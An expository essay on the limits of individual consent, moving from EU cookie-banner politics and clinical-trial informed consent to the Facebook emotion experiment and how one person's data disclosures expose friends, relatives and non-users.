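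A browser signal goes further than Apple's prompt because the user sets a privacy preference once, and the browser or device sends it automatically to every site. Browsers offered a "Do Not Track" setting more than 15 years ago, but the advertising industry ignored it (Dachwitz, 2026, *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*). Germany later created a legal framework for services that manage people's consent, but its digital ministry left websites free to disregard the services' signals. By June 2026 the regulator had certified one such service.

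The Global Privacy Control has fared better because some laws make it binding. It adds a value to each request the browser sends, telling the site not to sell or share the person's data. California treats the signal as a valid opt-out, and in 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. Until recently, though, neither Chrome nor Safari had the setting built in, so their users needed an add-on or a different browser. A California law passed in October 2025 requires every browser to include such a setting from 1 January 2027.

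The Global Privacy Control signal belongs to the US system of opt-out consent. If someone never finds the setting, her browser sends no signal and the site may go on selling her data. The signal also fits badly with EU law, which requires consent for storing a tracking cookie whether or not the company sells the data. *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026) cites research from May 2026 which found that the Global Privacy Control could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them unless legislators clarified the law. A European signal would also have to be able to express consent. Researchers in Vienna and civil society groups have designed one, called Advanced Data Protection Control, which lets a person allow particular companies to use her data for particular purposes.

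### The fight over Article 88b

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring websites to obey privacy choices sent by a browser, an operating system or a specialised program. This rule, Article 88b, was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that otherwise mostly eases companies' obligations under EU data law. Dachwitz explains that the software would have managed a person's choice for each site rather than refusing all tracking. The draft exempted news media because the Commission did not want to endanger the press's advertising income. Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR, guaranteed a one-click refusal and stopped a site from asking again for six months.

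Advertising companies and publishers opposed Article 88b. According to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* (2026), they feared that fewer people would consent and that they could collect less data for targeted advertising. Governments also opposed it, and Germany and France warned of harm to European business. On 18 June 2026 the Council, in which the member states negotiate, removed the article from its text. Governments said they wanted a fuller assessment of the article's impact before deciding.

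The industry's prediction that many people would refuse if asked once, in a standard way, is probably right, and the response to Apple's prompt supports it. But it is an awkward argument for keeping banners, because it implies that part of the consent sites now collect depends on asking repeatedly and in a format the sites control. A better argument is that one setting may be too blunt. A reader might be happy for her local newspaper to earn more from its adverts but want to refuse every other site. If she never adjusts the setting for the newspaper, it will lose income she would willingly have given it.

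On 10 September, 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and academic groups asked EU lawmakers to restore Article 88b. The *Open Letter* (2026) from the Austrian privacy group noyb and its allies argues that signals would save Europeans hundreds of millions of hours a year and that banners persist because they trick people into giving up their rights. In response to the demand for more evidence, the letter cites California, where sites can read a signal and the state can enforce it. California gives the Council much less evidence about revenue, because companies there can track anyone who doesn't object. The coalition opposes most of the rest of the package and described Article 88b as the only simplification in it that would benefit people.

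The governments were not persuaded, and on 21 October their ambassadors agreed a negotiating position that strikes out both articles, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The rules on cookie consent would stay in the ePrivacy Directive. Sites would not need consent for six listed purposes, including counting their audience and measuring adverts matched only to the page, but they would have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany thought a three-month wait was long enough.

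Some banners would disappear under this plan, because sites that only measure their audience could stop asking for consent. Sites that use cookies for personalised advertising would still ask, with banners they design themselves. A four-month wait before asking again would spare people some repetition, but only on sites that store the refusal.

As of early December 2026, the European Parliament had not adopted a position. It plans to adopt one in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The two members in charge of the file disagree about the whole package. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants real deregulation. In October they were working through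 more than 1,500 amendments. Members were also divided over the cookie proposal and waiting for a study of banners. Parliament could still restore Article 88b, but it would then have to persuade the Council, which has rejected it.

### People who send no signal

Suppose Parliament succeeds, every site obeys, and the woman with the messaging app sets her browser to refuse all tracking. The setting reflects what she wants better than any banner did, but it governs only what companies store on her device and read from it. If her teenage son borrows her laptop, her choice applies to him too. If she had allowed tracking, the trackers would have added his searches to her profile.

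The signal doesn't help her contacts, because the messaging app uploads her address book regardless of the cookie preferences her browser sends to websites. The dentist may have set his browser to refuse everything, but it sends his refusal only to the sites he visits.

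## Does informed consent work better in medicine?

Researchers who run a clinical trial normally have to explain it to each patient, answer her questions and get her signature on a form that an ethics committee has already approved. A website visitor, by contrast, can dismiss a cookie banner in a second without anyone checking what she thought she was agreeing to. No other widely used consent system requires as much as clinical trials do, so medical research is a good test of what consent can achieve.

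The rules grew out of the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, and the Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists five elements of consent. Participants must be capable of deciding and must do so voluntarily. Researchers must disclose the study's purpose, risks, possible benefits and alternatives. Participants must then understand this information and how it applies to them, and make a decision. When the woman with the messaging app tapped "allow", the firm could be sure only that she had made a decision.

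### What trial participants understand

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies in which researchers asked trial participants, or the parents of children in trials, what they had agreed to.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| The possible benefits | 74.0% |
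| The study's purpose | 69.6% |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

These results are much better than those for privacy policies. Three-quarters of trial participants knew they could leave, whereas most chatbot users in the surveys didn't know they could opt out of training. But only about half of trial participants understood randomisation (chance decides who gets which treatment) or placebo (a dummy treatment used for comparison). Each figure is a separate average, so the table doesn't show how many people understood everything, though that share must be lower still.

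The scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. Two-thirds of participants seemed to understand the risks, but only slightly more than half could name one. People did worse on several points when they had to answer in their own words instead of picking from a list. Some interviews took place years after consent, so participants may have understood a risk when they signed and later forgotten it.

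Participants in low-income countries were less likely to understand that they could refuse or leave. Tam and colleagues suggest that some patients there may not dare to because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, a patient who tells an interviewer that she couldn't leave may be describing her situation accurately, and a clearer form would not help her.

Understanding of these points did not improve measurably over 30 years. People may already understand as much as they ever will, or trials may have become more complicated as explanations got better. Tam and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that the data may have been too noisy to show a modest gain. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's later review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), again found that patients' understanding was limited.

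### What helps

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve understanding, all tested in randomised trials. Better consent forms seemed to raise scores by 2.2 standard deviations, a very large effect, in simulations where people only imagined joining a study. In real studies the gain was about 0.6 standard deviations, and the data were compatible with no gain.

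A much larger test followed within START, an international trial of when people with HIV should begin treatment. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) assigned 154 clinics to use either the standard form, of about 5,900 words, or a plainer one of about 1,800. Among 4,229 participants, 82% of those given the standard form and 80% of those given the concise one knew that their treatment would be chosen at random. The shorter form made no difference to satisfaction either.

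Both groups scored far higher on randomisation than the 52% in the pooled data. The question was multiple choice, which helps, but almost half the clinics also reported spending an hour or more explaining the trial. Participants probably learned most of what they knew from staff and little from the form.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico et al., 2026) tested forms without the conversation by asking 334 American adults to imagine joining a stroke study. Those who read the 21-page form from a real trial answered 66% of questions correctly. Readers of a 14-page version in much simpler language got 79% right, but readers of a three-page version got only 69%, and more of them wanted to know more about the study's procedures. Simplifying helped more here than it had with privacy notices, perhaps because timers on each page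 discouraged people from skipping ahead. Of those who read the 21-page form, 93% said they were well informed, although the group as a whole got about a third of the answers wrong.

Talking to someone may improve patients' understanding more than any form. In the review by Nishimura and colleagues, extra discussion raised understanding significantly in three of six comparisons, a better record than forms or videos had, though six is a small number. In one trial, cancer patients who also had a phone call with a specialist nurse scored 83% on average, compared with 66% for those who didn't. A hospital that enrols 200 patients can pay for such calls, but a website with millions of visitors can't.

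Software might make such explanations easier to provide. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (2023), a review of 35 studies with 13,281 participants, found that people who consented electronically understood trials better than those who used paper, though they took longer. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of AI in the consent process, most of them about surgery and other treatment rather than research. Only three were randomised trials. The results look promising, including better understanding of risks than after a talk with a physician, but they varied too much to pool. The studies date from 2020 to 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models.

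Another difficulty is that researchers sometimes can't tell participants what they are consenting to. A biobank, for example, stores samples and health data for studies that nobody has designed yet. One response is dynamic consent, in which participants use a website to follow the research and change their choices over the years. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* describes a study in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, that has worked this way since 2011, which shows that the system can last. It is less clear whether it improves decisions. Supporters expect more trust and control, while critics warn of "consent fatigue", a problem familiar from cookie banners. Before assessing a similar platform for genetic research in *Evaluation of CTRL* (2023), researchers had called for formal evaluations to settle the dispute. These platforms also don't ask for the consent of a participant's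 relatives, who share some of the DNA she donates.

### The therapeutic misconception

In 1982 Paul Appelbaum and colleagues described interviews with psychiatric patients who had joined drug trials. Some could explain randomisation in general but didn't believe it applied to them. One patient, asked how they would receive treatment, replied, "I hope it isn't by chance", and said that everyone would probably get the medication they needed. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2023) retell the exchange in *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research*. Appelbaum's group called this mistake the therapeutic misconception, in which a person takes research for treatment and fails to see that a trial exists to produce knowledge for future patients.

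Some researchers thought only psychiatric patients would make this mistake, but Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Misconception* reports that later studies found it among patients with many different conditions. In interviews for *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals* (2023), a cancer patient recalled hearing that a computer would allocate treatments at random, and concluded that staff would enter the details of each case and the computer would pick the most appropriate treatment. A staff member remembered patients agreeing to a trial and then asking, "Which treatment are you going to pick for me?"

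A trial can be worse for a patient than ordinary care even if the new drug is harmless. Her doctor may be unable to adjust the dose or add another medicine, she may get a placebo, and she may have biopsies that serve only the research. For *Therapeutic misconception and the appreciation of risks in clinical trials*, Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues (2004) interviewed 155 people in 40 trials and asked them directly about the disadvantages of taking part. Almost a quarter could name none. Nearly half mentioned risks of the experimental treatment, usually side effects, but only 13.5% mentioned risks from the research design.

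How common the misconception is depends on how it is defined. *Clinical Trials and Medical Care* (Henderson, Churchill and colleagues, 2007) describes a workshop at which leading scholars could not agree whether a trial's purpose is only to help future patients or also to help those enrolled. It also cites a survey in which a fifth of oncologists thought the main purpose of research was to give participants state-of-the-art therapy. American cancer guidelines, quoted by Heynemann and colleagues, state that the best management for any cancer patient is in a clinical trial. Some patients may be repeating what their doctors believe.

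The belief is also becoming less wrong in some early cancer trials. In those sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute, the share of patients whose tumours responded rose from about 4% in 1974–1982 to 12% in 2000–2019. That is still a poor chance, and patients whose tumours shrink don't always live longer. But joining for that chance is not obviously a mistake for someone who has no other treatment left and knows the figure.

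Researchers can reduce the misconception fairly easily. In *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017) showed patients a 12-minute slideshow on why trials use randomisation, blinding and fixed doses. It lowered their scores on a 10-to-50 scale of the misconception by about five points. About 52% were then willing to join a hypothetical trial, compared with 56% of those who saw only the usual information. The study was too small to rule out a real drop in recruitment.

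### Limits that volunteers cannot waive

Many people join trials without understanding how they work, but medicine doesn't rely on consent alone to protect them. An ethics committee, known in the US as an institutional review board, examines the study before researchers approach anyone. Under the federal rules that govern most publicly funded research, the board can approve a study only if it finds that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. Without that approval the study can't go ahead, however many people would volunteer. Notice and choice doesn't limit the risks that people can be asked to accept.

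The limits are tighter for people who can't consent. US rules let a parent enrol a child in research that offers the child no direct benefit, but generally only if the risk is no more than slightly above minimal.

Boards can edit the consent form but can't supervise the conversation, which seems to matter more. Emanuel and colleagues add that boards commonly require standard passages that nobody has tested for clarity, and that these passages average 463 words at a reading level suited to 16- or 17-year-olds.

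A more basic complaint is that review boards are paternalistic. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026) argues that the line between research and last-resort therapy blurs for a terminally ill patient, and that a board infringes her autonomy when it treats her view of a trial as an error to correct. This argument is strong when she understands the odds and bears the risk herself, but much weaker when most of the people a study recruits misunderstand it, because a board has to set one rule for all of them. Her autonomy also cannot justify risks to other people.

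### People whom researchers cannot ask one by one

Some studies can't rely on individual consent. To test a radio campaign on handwashing, researchers must broadcast it in some towns and not in others, and residents can't opt out of their town's assignment. Studies that randomly assign whole groups, such as villages, schools or hospital wards, are called cluster-randomised trials.

*The Ottawa Statement* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) was the first international ethics guidance for such trials. It defines a research participant as anyone whose interests may be affected by the study's interventions or data collection, including people whose environment the researchers deliberately change. The town's residents are therefore participants even if they never meet a researcher. Researchers should get their consent unless an ethics committee waives it, which it may do only if the study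 would otherwise be unfeasible and poses no more than minimal risk.

A mayor or hospital director may have the authority to allow the study in the town or hospital, and the researchers should ask for that permission when the trial substantially affects the group's interests. But Weijer and colleagues hold that these gatekeepers cannot consent on behalf of the individuals. So when researchers can't ask people for consent, the guidance relies on a limit to the risk and on an independent committee, which enforces that limit and must decide whether the missing consent is acceptable.

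The statement is harder to apply to ordinary health care. In *Ethical and regulatory issues of pragmatic cluster randomized trials*, Anderson, Califf and Sugarman (2015) found that it left several problems open, some of which came from US regulations. A hospital can change its cleaning routine on every ward without asking patients, but may need a committee's approval to change it on half of them and compare the results.

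### Bystanders

The Ottawa definition covers people a study sets out to affect but is less clear about people it affects by accident. In a human challenge study, for example, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or learn about a disease. A volunteer can accept the risk of illness for herself, but she might infect her flatmate or a stranger on the bus.

US regulations set no specific limit on research risks to bystanders and don't require their consent, as Steel (2026) points out in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*. This is odd, because a child who can't consent gets a stricter limit than an adult volunteer, while a bystander, who didn't consent either, gets no specific limit. The regulations also instruct review boards not to count as risks the long-range effects of applying a study's results, such as effects on public policy.

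Steel rejects asking everyone at risk for consent, because nearly every trial affects outsiders, if only through extra traffic around the clinic, and a single refusal would stop the research. He compares trials with driving, which puts each pedestrian at a tiny risk without giving any of them a veto. He is more sympathetic to letting whole communities set the rules, an idea also raised about releases of genetically modified insects.

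The alternative is to bring the risk close to zero. In 2017 a panel that considered infecting volunteers with the Zika virus adopted that standard, since bystanders generally can't know about the danger, avoid it or agree to it. It judged such a trial premature, partly because volunteers might pass the virus to sexual partners and, through them, to unborn children. The volunteers' own consent could not resolve that concern. Researchers can reduce these risks by isolating volunteers while they are infectious, although *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* notes that this places a heavy burden on the volunteers. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* describes a simpler solution for malaria, in which researchers in several countries where the disease is common ran their studies in cities without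 the mosquitoes that carry it.

Data can harm bystanders too. Some health studies ask people to wear cameras, microphones or location trackers, which also record whoever is nearby. *Acceptance of Mobile Health in Communities Underrepresented in Biomedical Research* calls these people "by-catch". They don't meet the legal definition of a human subject, so a review board may not consider them. One Latino participant worried that a GPS tracker could create legal trouble for undocumented people, who could face deportation, if they travelled with the person wearing it.

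### The Facebook experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed, the stream of friends' posts they see when they log in. It was testing whether emotions spread from person to person through written posts alone.

Software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. It then withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out on any given viewing of the feed. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. For control groups, the software left out a similar share of posts at random. Researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

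Adam Kramer of Facebook, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points and that of negative words rose by 0.04. Holding back negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. These changes are tiny, and counting words is a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word. The paper argued that across a network of Facebook's size, even so small an effect would still amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

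According to the paper's one sentence on consent, the study was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy, to which all users agree when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Agreeing to the policy doesn't meet the medical research standard for informed consent. Facebook hadn't told the users about the experiment, so they couldn't understand it, decline it or withdraw from it. Forbes later reported that the policy hadn't mentioned research at the time. Facebook added the word in May 2012, four months after the experiment.

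Ethics review did not make up for the missing consent either. The review board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided it did not need to examine the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal research rules. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out. Kramer apologised for the anxiety the paper had caused.

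Defenders of the experiment included the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who argued that a review board could properly have approved it without full consent, because the risk was low and telling people in advance might have spoiled the result. Facebook already chose which posts to show, and companies routinely test such changes on their users without publishing anything. Punishing Facebook for publishing could discourage others from doing so. This is a fair point, and the harm to any one user was probably slight. But a waiver of consent requires someone independent to assess the risks, including those to users who were already depressed, and Facebook had not obtained one. In October 2014 it announced an internal review process for its research.

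Even that process would have dealt mainly with the people whose feeds Facebook altered, but the experiment also affected the friends who had written the posts. If someone announced a death in the family that week, her post used the kind of words the software screened for, and fewer of her friends may have seen it.

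## What does one person's consent reveal about other people?

One person's disclosures can affect people who have never dealt with the company collecting the data, because a fact about one person is often a fact about others. A woman who tells a genealogy site that her mother had Huntington's disease also reveals that each of her brothers had a 50% chance of inheriting it. The term "data externality" covers both what one person's data reveals about others and how that affects them.

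### Ties, similarity and difference

In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) sort the ways one person's disclosure can expose another by the connection between the two people, which can be a social tie, a similarity or a difference.

In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through the people she is connected to. The woman with the messaging app creates one when she passes on her dentist's number. Natalie Ram, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend recent scholarship, lists several other forms. A police officer's body camera records bystanders along with the suspect. Investigators can identify an unknown person through a known one, as when DNA from a crime scene partly matches a relative's profile. They may also start watching a suspect's friends because of the tie itself. Social pressure offers some protection, since a friend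 who passes on secrets may lose the friendship, but it can't restrain a third cousin who doesn't know that the person she is exposing exists.

Inferences from similarity don't require people to have any relationship. An observer knows something about some people and assumes it of others who resemble them. Car insurers charge a careful 19-year-old more because of crashes that other 19-year-olds had. People recognise age as a trait and can organise around it, as they can around sex or race, but advertisers also group people by patterns that nobody thinks of as a trait, such as buying the same four products in one month. Barocas and Levy think these groupings are harder to resist because members don't know they belong to a group and feel no solidarity with the rest. Barocas and Levy don't condemn all such reasoning, though. Treating people as members of a category offends the intuition that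 each deserves individual judgement, but insurance and everyday life both depend on generalising.

In a difference-based dependency, one person's disclosure shows how somebody else is unlike her. If nine of the ten people in an office prove that they were elsewhere when a document leaked, they expose the tenth. With enough data on ordinary behaviour, an observer can also spot whoever departs from it. Even silence can count against someone. If an insurer offers a discount to drivers who install a tracking device, and most careful drivers accept, the insurer may read a refusal as a sign of bad driving. Trying to hide can also make a person more conspicuous. Ram's review cites the US National Security Agency, which treated encryption itself as a reason to keep a message. Barocas and Levy conclude that the best protection is to restrict mass collection, since a person stands out only against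 a large body of data about everyone else.

### The tyranny of the minority

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how companies exploit similarity on a large scale. In its main example, the American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A small number had told Target by signing up for its baby shower registry. Its analysts compared these women's purchases with other customers', found the buying habits that set them apart, and looked for those habits in the records of customers who had not disclosed a pregnancy.

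Only the women on Target's baby registry had told the company they were pregnant. Target could estimate whether other customers were pregnant from their ordinary shopping records, which it already had. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few who disclose make the choice for everyone else. The more closely the people who consent resemble the whole population, the less one person's refusal protects her, because the company can better estimate the answer she withheld.

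The minority can be very small, because the number of examples needed to learn a pattern depends mainly on how strong the pattern is and hardly at all on how many people the company will apply it to. If a shop can learn the signs of pregnancy from 20,000 registered customers, that number is enough whether it has one million other customers or fifty million. *You Are Who You Know* (Mislove and colleagues, 2010), which Barocas and Nissenbaum cite, reports a similar result for Facebook. When a fifth of users revealed attributes such as their university course, the researchers could often infer the same attributes for the rest with more than 80% accuracy, using only the pattern of friendships.

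The argument has limits. Women who join a registry may shop differently from those who don't, so the pattern may not hold for some of the people it is meant to describe. The public doesn't know how often Target's guesses were right, and a wrong guess can still do harm, since a company may treat a woman as pregnant when she isn't. A shop also learns little about someone who pays cash and has no loyalty card. And "tyranny" is a harsh word for a process that also does a lot of good. Doctors learn that a drug damages the liver because a few thousand patients let researchers record what happened to them, and everyone who takes the drug later benefits.

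A better notice would not stop Target from making such inferences. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that even if everyone fully understood the terms and chose rationally for themselves, their choices would still determine what companies could infer about people who had chosen differently. The notice would also be hard to write. Solow-Niederman points out in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022) that machine learning can draw conclusions from data that seems innocuous or irrelevant, so nobody can tell in advance which facts to guard.

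### What friends give away

The best-known case of friends exposing one another's data began in 2014 with a personality quiz app on Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, built the app and passed its data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American election campaigns. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect information about their users' friends as well, unless the friends had changed a setting that few of them knew about. In April 2018 Facebook estimated that the app might have shared the data of up to 87 million people, or about 320 for each person who installed it.

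Facebook described the 87 million as a maximum because it didn't know exactly what data the app had taken. The Federal Trade Commission later found that the app had collected data on 50 to 65 million friends of its American users, including at least 30 million identifiable US consumers. By either estimate, well over 99% of the people affected had not installed the app.

Kogan's project relied on similarities between people as well as ties between them. The quiz-takers supplied their answers and the pages they had "liked", which let him build a model linking likes to personality. He could then score the personalities of their friends, who had never taken the quiz, from the friends' likes alone. It is doubtful that this helped any candidate. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had mostly used commonplace methods, and that some of the company's own staff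 were uneasy about how it advertised them. Still, tens of millions of people had lost control of their data because a friend had taken the quiz.

Facebook could say that the friends had consented through their settings, which would make their consent defective rather than missing. Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2020), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent in Online Social Networks*, argue that individual consent suits dealings between two separate parties that affect nobody else, which almost never occur on a social network. They would let people make their consent conditional on that of their contacts. In practice, friends got blunter protection from Facebook, which by the spring of 2015 had stopped most apps from collecting their data, whatever the installer agreed to.

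People who never join a social network have no privacy settings to change there. Facebook and its rivals have long invited members to upload their contacts, and David Garcia studied what a company could learn from those lists about people without accounts. *Leaking Privacy and Shadow Profiles in Online Social Networks* (2017) reconstructs the growth of Friendster, a defunct social network, from an archived copy. At each stage, Garcia treated people who joined later as outsiders and tried to predict their relationship status and sexual orientation from the profiles of members who knew them. He then checked his predictions against what these people wrote about themselves after joining.

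The predictions were better than chance, and they improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists. Each of these increased the effect of the other. Garcia could test only people who eventually joined, because he had no data to check his predictions about anyone else, and people who never join may be harder to predict. But his results suggest that each new member who uploads an address book makes the remaining outsiders slightly easier to profile.

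In *Information Flow Reveals Prediction Limits in Online Social Activity* (2019), James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell collected the public posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 accounts each user mentioned most often. They used information theory to estimate the highest accuracy any method could reach in predicting a user's next word from earlier text. Posts from those 15 accounts alone allowed 95% of the accuracy achievable in principle, and posts from eight or nine of them were about as informative as the user's own.

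The 95% figure is a share of the highest accuracy possible, which is well below 100% because nobody can reliably guess the next word of a tweet. It does not mean that friends make a person 95% predictable. Bagrow and colleagues also measured the information in the text and did not build a system that extracts it. Predicting words is not the same as predicting illness or politics, although people who write about the same things often have other things in common. The researchers chose each user's friends by looking at whom the user mentioned. A company can't do that for someone who never posts, though uploaded address books would be a reasonable substitute.

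### Relatives

Genetic data is the clearest case because relatives share DNA whether or not they have met. *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches* (Erlich et al., 2018) analyzed data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. It estimated that about 60% of searches for an American of European descent would find a third cousin (someone who shares a pair of great-great-grandparents) or a closer relative. It also estimated that a database covering 2% of a population would provide such a match for nearly everyone in that population. The estimates apply to people of European descent because they make up most of these companies' customers. People of other backgrounds are harder to trace for now.

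To get from a third-cousin match to a person's name, a genealogist traces the cousin's family tree back to the shared ancestors and then forward through their other descendants. Erlich and colleagues calculated that a typical match leaves about 850 candidates. Knowing the person's sex, their age to within five years and where they live to within 100 miles reduces the list to about 17, few enough to check one by one.

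Police in California had already used the method to find the Golden State Killer, who committed a series of murders and rapes in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators entered DNA from a crime scene into GEDmatch, a free site where people upload their test results to find relatives. The site had more than 650,000 profiles, according to the R Street Institute's *Golden State Killer case ushers in new era of fourth-party consent*. Profiles of the killer's family members led police to Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer, whom they arrested in April 2018. He pleaded guilty to 13 murders two years later.

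DeAngelo's relatives had uploaded their DNA to learn about their ancestry, but he had never uploaded his. Few people would say that he should have been able to stop them, or that they wronged him. His capture benefited everyone else, and anyone who argues against exposing people without their consent has to account for such cases. The same search would work just as well on a woman who had left an abusive family, or on an anonymous donor to a research project. Erlich and colleagues identified one research participant this way to show that it could be done.

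After complaints, the genealogy site GEDmatch changed its rules in 2019 so that police could search only the DNA profiles of people who opted in. By that November, about 185,000 of its 1.3 million users had opted in, but a Florida judge had allowed a detective to search the whole database. An opt-in is fairer to the person who uploads her DNA, but her cousins have no say, and a cousin who refuses gains little if another agrees. In the US, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act protects relatives directly. It bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, including information about their family members, whoever disclosed it. It doesn't cover life insurance or the police.

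In 2023, attackers got into about 14,000 accounts at the genetic testing company 23andMe, or 0.1% of its customers, by trying passwords stolen from other websites where those customers had reused them. From those accounts they could see information about some 6.9 million people, roughly 490 for each account. Most of these people had turned on a feature called DNA Relatives, which shows a customer's name, ancestry and other details to people who share some of their DNA. The attackers then offered lists of customers with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale.

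Unlike DeAngelo, these people had opted in. They had agreed to let relatives see their profiles, and could not have known that their safety would depend on whether a distant cousin had reused an old password. A clearer notice could have warned them, but it would not have helped family members who had never taken a test, some of whose surnames and locations were also in the exposed profiles.

### Addresses for pizza

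An experiment at MIT suggests that users mostly don't think about their friends before agreeing to share data, though doing so might help them protect one another. In 2014 researchers offered every undergraduate there $100 in bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the offer to study how people treat private data, and reported the results in *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017). They asked the students for the email addresses of their closest friends. Half the students, chosen at random, were also promised a pizza to share with those friends.

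A student who wanted to protect her friends could enter invalid addresses. Few did so even without the offer of pizza, and the offer cut the share who gave only invalid addresses by about half. It had this effect both on students who had said that privacy mattered to them and on those who had said it didn't.

Many students may have reasonably judged that their friends wouldn't mind, since a fellow student's email address is hardly a secret, the researchers belonged to their own university, and the friends were to share the pizza. The popular account, in which students sold out their friends for pizza, is therefore overstated. The experiment doesn't show that they would give away a friend's medical history on the same terms, but it does show that a trivial reward can change how people treat information about others, and that what they say about privacy is a poor guide to what they will do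 with someone else's. Whoever buys data from one person therefore gets information about her friends almost free, which is one reason to doubt that markets price such data properly.

Asking users to be more considerate would not help much either. Barocas and Levy point out that people can scarcely manage decisions about their own privacy, so it makes little sense to expect them to weigh everybody else's interests in each decision too.

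### Does an inference violate anyone's rights?

Philosophers disagree about whether the people exposed in these ways have been wronged. Skopek's *Untangling Privacy* distinguishes a loss of privacy, which depends on what others learn, from a violation, which depends on how they learn it. A customer whose pregnancy Target has guessed has lost some privacy, but whether Target violated her rights depends on how it made that guess.

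Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that nobody violates a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him", and that people who put information where others can see it give up their claim to it. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018), Rumbold and Wilson think her view implies that these people also give up their claim to whatever others can infer from the information. They reject that conclusion because they hold that a person can waive a right only on purpose. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her DNA online to encourage research, not knowing that it reveals a genetic disorder she has kept secret. In their view, a researcher who spots the disorder and tells the newspapers violates her right, because she never meant to disclose it.

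Rumbold and Wilson accept the awkward consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set out to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told nobody. But they hold that people have a duty to respect this right only where they have reason to think that someone wants a fact kept private, and that a good enough reason can override it. Their argument concerns what a person has made public herself, but it seems to apply with more force to the dentist or to a Friendster outsider, who have published nothing and so can't have waived the right, even by accident.

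Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. If a man tells a doctor that he is on dialysis, the doctor may conclude that his kidneys have failed, even if the man doesn't realise that the one implies the other. Mainz considers each step permissible and sees no point at which a violation could occur. He also thinks it strange to say that merely having a thought could violate someone's rights.

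He then turns to a harder case, in which the information comes from other people. Suppose you have no Facebook account and hide your politics, but your friends post about theirs, and Facebook correctly guesses that you agree with them. Mainz denies that this violates your right to privacy. People constantly infer things about one acquaintance from what another tells them, and he argues that Facebook's greater scale and accuracy make no difference in principle. Facebook may still act wrongly if it uses the guess to manipulate your vote.

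The comparison with everyday guessing is persuasive about the guess itself, but less reassuring to the person concerned. An acquaintance's hunch usually stays vague and has no consequences, whereas a company can store millions of guesses and act on them for years. Mainz can accept this, since he thinks the wrong lies in how the guess is used. The disagreement then matters mainly for whether the law should forbid drawing the conclusion or only acting on it in harmful ways.

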